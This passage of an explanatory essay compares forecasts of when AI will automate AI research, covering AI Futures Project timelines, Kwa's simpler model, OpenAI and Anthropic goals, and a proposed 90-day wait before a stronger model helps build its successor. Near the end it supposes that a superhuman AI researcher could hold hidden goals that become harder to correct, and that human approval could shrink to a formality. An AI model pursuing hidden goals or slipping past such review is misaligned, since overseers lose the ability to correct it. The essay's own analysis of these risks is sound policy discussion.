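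Two of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, gave their own dates after adjusting the model's results. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2030 for the automated coder and 2031 for the superhuman researcher, which leaves roughly a year in which people would contribute little besides research taste. Lifland's median for automated coding was mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would come before mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. The range is so wide partly because many of the model's inputs are intuitive guesses, as its creators acknowledge.

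### Three revisions in a year

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's forecast for the automated coder up to mid-2028 and Lifland's up to mid-2030. New models had continued a fast trend on METR's time horizon measure, and both forecasters shortened their estimates of its doubling time, to 4 and 4.5 months.

In August the AI Futures Project added a simpler method based on coding "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift is 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder would give an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

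The result depends heavily on survey answers. If uplift doubled every 3.5 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest once corrected for one unusually strong model, the date would be late 2027. If the true uplift in August was only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the date would be spring 2030.

The largest revision came in November, in response to METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive. All the forecasters now think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In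 August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues checked this against several simpler calculations. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extending the uplift that employees report gives mid-2028. These calculations are not fully independent, because most use data from Anthropic and several use METR's estimate. The group published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

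In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also notes that under exponential growth, a small error in the rate can shift the predicted date by a lot.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are changing their forecasts too quickly. One objection is that even after AI research is automated, AI might still lack the data to match experts in other fields. That would not prolong the human limit on AI research itself. Tadepalli also objects that extra chips for experiments may explain part of the acceleration, which is relevant to how long that limit would last.

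### A forecast without full automation

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026, has 8 adjustable parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its author, Thomas Kwa, deliberately made several assumptions that delay automation. Tasks cannot substitute for each other, and AI never automates 100% of research. Research output is

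(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

L is human labour, f is the share of tasks that AI has automated and C is computing power. The exponents α and ζ describe how much more research the lab gets from more labour and more computing power, respectively. People work only on the tasks that remain, so L/(1 − f) is the same cap as in the halving example. Agents are always fast enough that human work limits the labour side.

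In Kwa's model, the workforce doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. A lab with 1,500 researchers at the start of 2026 would have 12,000 by the start of 2029. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that.

The automated share rises with AI's capability along an S-shaped curve. Going from 50% to 73% takes a 4.5- to 67-fold increase in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. A second increase of the same size brings the share to 88%, and a third brings it to 95%. Each increase removes roughly half of the remaining human work, much like the yearly halvings in the example, but the share never reaches 100%.

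The median simulation passes 99% automation in late 2032, although the note also gives mid-2032. People would then do less than 1% of the original work, so the cap on labour would be at least 100 times its starting level. But with α at about 0.21, near the middle of Kwa's range, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only about 2.6 times as fast if computing power stays the same. The much larger gains in the simulations also need many more chips.

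Kwa tested how much each assumption matters and found that automation comes later mainly if software gets harder to improve or if improvements in capability automate fewer tasks. The median falls after 2036 only if both assumptions are unfavourable. Kwa doesn't put much weight on the exact dates, having spent about 15 hours on the project. The forecast also predates most of 2026's acceleration, so late 2032 now looks like a cautious estimate. GATE, which models research more crudely, predicts human-level AI in 2034 with its median settings.

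### Company goals with dates

OpenAI set two deadlines in October 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

On 6 September 2026, within its deadline, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal by its own definition and measurements. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents' record on long coding tasks makes the announcement believable, though people often had to step in.

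An intern of this kind does not end the human limit, because someone still has to define its tasks. OpenAI says that even the system it plans for March 2028 would work under human supervision. If that system needed frequent supervision, OpenAI could meet the deadline and still be short of experienced researchers.

In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a forecast for a more demanding milestone, an AI model fully training its successor. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that he saw a better than 60% chance of this happening by the end of 2028. A person could then tell the system to make a better version of itself, and it would do so completely autonomously. Axios calls the announcement "a positioning play" by a company that has built its brand on responsibility.

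Clark's milestone could arrive before human hours stop mattering. Suppose an AI system can build a better successor in two years by itself, or in one year with a thousand good researchers. A company in a hurry would keep the researchers, and hiring more might still help. The human limit ends only when researchers no longer speed up the work.

### Why the forecasts disagree

Some of the disagreement is about how much of the work people still do today. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, that share depends on how strongly research responds to labour. With Kwa's middle value for α, labour must have grown about 12-fold, which would leave people with 8% of the original work. With Ryan Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, labour must have grown only 2.6-fold, which would leave them with 38%. These calculations rest on the same assumptions as the halving example.

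The 8% is hard to believe, since Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August. Either research responds more strongly to labour than Kwa assumed, or AI caused less of the acceleration. At 38%, the human limit would be close to the start of the halving example, and an eightfold computing cap would not replace it for well over a year.

#### How fast research taste improves

The AI Futures Model estimates that the best researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as the median one. An AI with median taste would therefore need two doublings to match the best researcher. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency of leading models on TasteVal doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and now doubles every 3 months. Going from median to best would take six months at the newer rate and more than two years at the older one.

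Less than a year of data supports the faster rate, and the data don't cover the choice of problems. If AI improves at choosing problems at the old rate and at designing experiments at the faster one, people could spend two years doing little except setting research direction.

#### Whether the last tasks are the hardest

The AI Futures Project and Kwa both use an S-shaped curve for automation, but their curves level off differently. In the AI Futures Model, the curve for coding levels off at 105%, so AI automates the last coding task at some finite level of capability. The group argues that a ceiling of exactly 100% would be unrealistic because people would always remain better at some important coding tasks. Kwa considers 105% somewhat arbitrary.

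This small difference matters a great deal near full automation. At the capability level where a curve that levels off at 105% reaches 100%, the same curve with a ceiling of 100% reaches about 95%. Research then needs no humans in the first case, while in the second the remaining human work still limits it to about 21 times its original speed. No existing data can distinguish the two curves, because research at AI companies has not reached that level of automation.

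Evidence on current tasks suggests that the last tasks to be automated will be harder. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's standard tasks, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's. The time horizon is therefore 40 to 60 times longer on the tasks that are easiest to check than on ordinary company work.

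If time horizons double every four months, models would take 21 to 24 months to reach the time horizon on ordinary company work that they now have on easily checked tasks. Research judgement could take longer, because a choice of research direction is harder to check than most company work. But companies might find easier ways to check results, which would shorten the delay without making the models better at the underlying work.

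### Approval kept by rule

All of these dates concern what AI could do. The AI Futures Project clarified in August that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically possible. Companies or governments could keep people in the process for longer.

In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a rule in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would have a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

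The cost of waiting depends on how much the new model would have helped, because the old one can keep working in the meantime. Suppose the next model would take 360 days to build with the old model's help:

| Research speed with the new model | Time without a wait | Time with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 180 days | 225 days |
| 10 times as fast | 36 days | 117 days |
| 100 times as fast | 4 days | 93 days |

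The wait adds a quarter to development time at a twofold speed-up and more than triples it at a tenfold speed-up. The four-day figure is unrealistic, because training a large model alone takes weeks. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its model in August, which lowered the model's probability of very fast progress. Even so, the rule would matter far more after full automation than it does now.

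The main argument for waiting is that people need time to find faults before a model starts to shape its successor. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, that is, to make it reliably pursue what people intend. If such a system had hidden goals, letting it improve AI further could make them much harder to correct. Lifland and colleagues also expect that China could probably steal the methods used to train such a system. They want an industry-wide pause, or at least much slower development, followed by an international agreement.

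OpenAI accepts part of this argument. It writes that companies should not necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement, and that the decision should depend on whether people can keep control and on informed democratic choices. It also expects automated researchers to help with safety, so a long wait could delay safety work too. A company could reduce that delay by letting the new model work on safety during the wait, but it would then be relying on a model it had not finished testing.

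A rule also needs a clear trigger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If experts can disagree about a threshold after seeing a company's private data, they could also disagree about whether a model is "much stronger". A company could also avoid the wait by making many improvements, each too small to trigger the rule.

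Competition gives companies a reason not to wait. In the tenfold case, a company without a wait could build three successive models in 108 days, even if none of them sped up the work further. A rival that waited 90 days would still be working on its first. The company that waits therefore bears most of the disadvantage, while others share the benefit if its caution prevents a disaster. A wait that applies to every company removes much of this disadvantage, but only if each can trust the others to comply.

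Secrecy makes that trust harder to establish. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Regulators or inspectors could see confidential evidence without publishing it, but they would need people who understand the research well enough to judge it, and the companies most want to hire those same people.

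Approval can also become a formality. If a manager signs off on each training run after reading a one-page summary written by an agent, the review delays the work by only minutes. The pace of research would then depend on computing power and the agents themselves. A rule can keep human judgement in control only if reviewers have enough time to examine the evidence and the authority to stop the work, and companies accept the delay.
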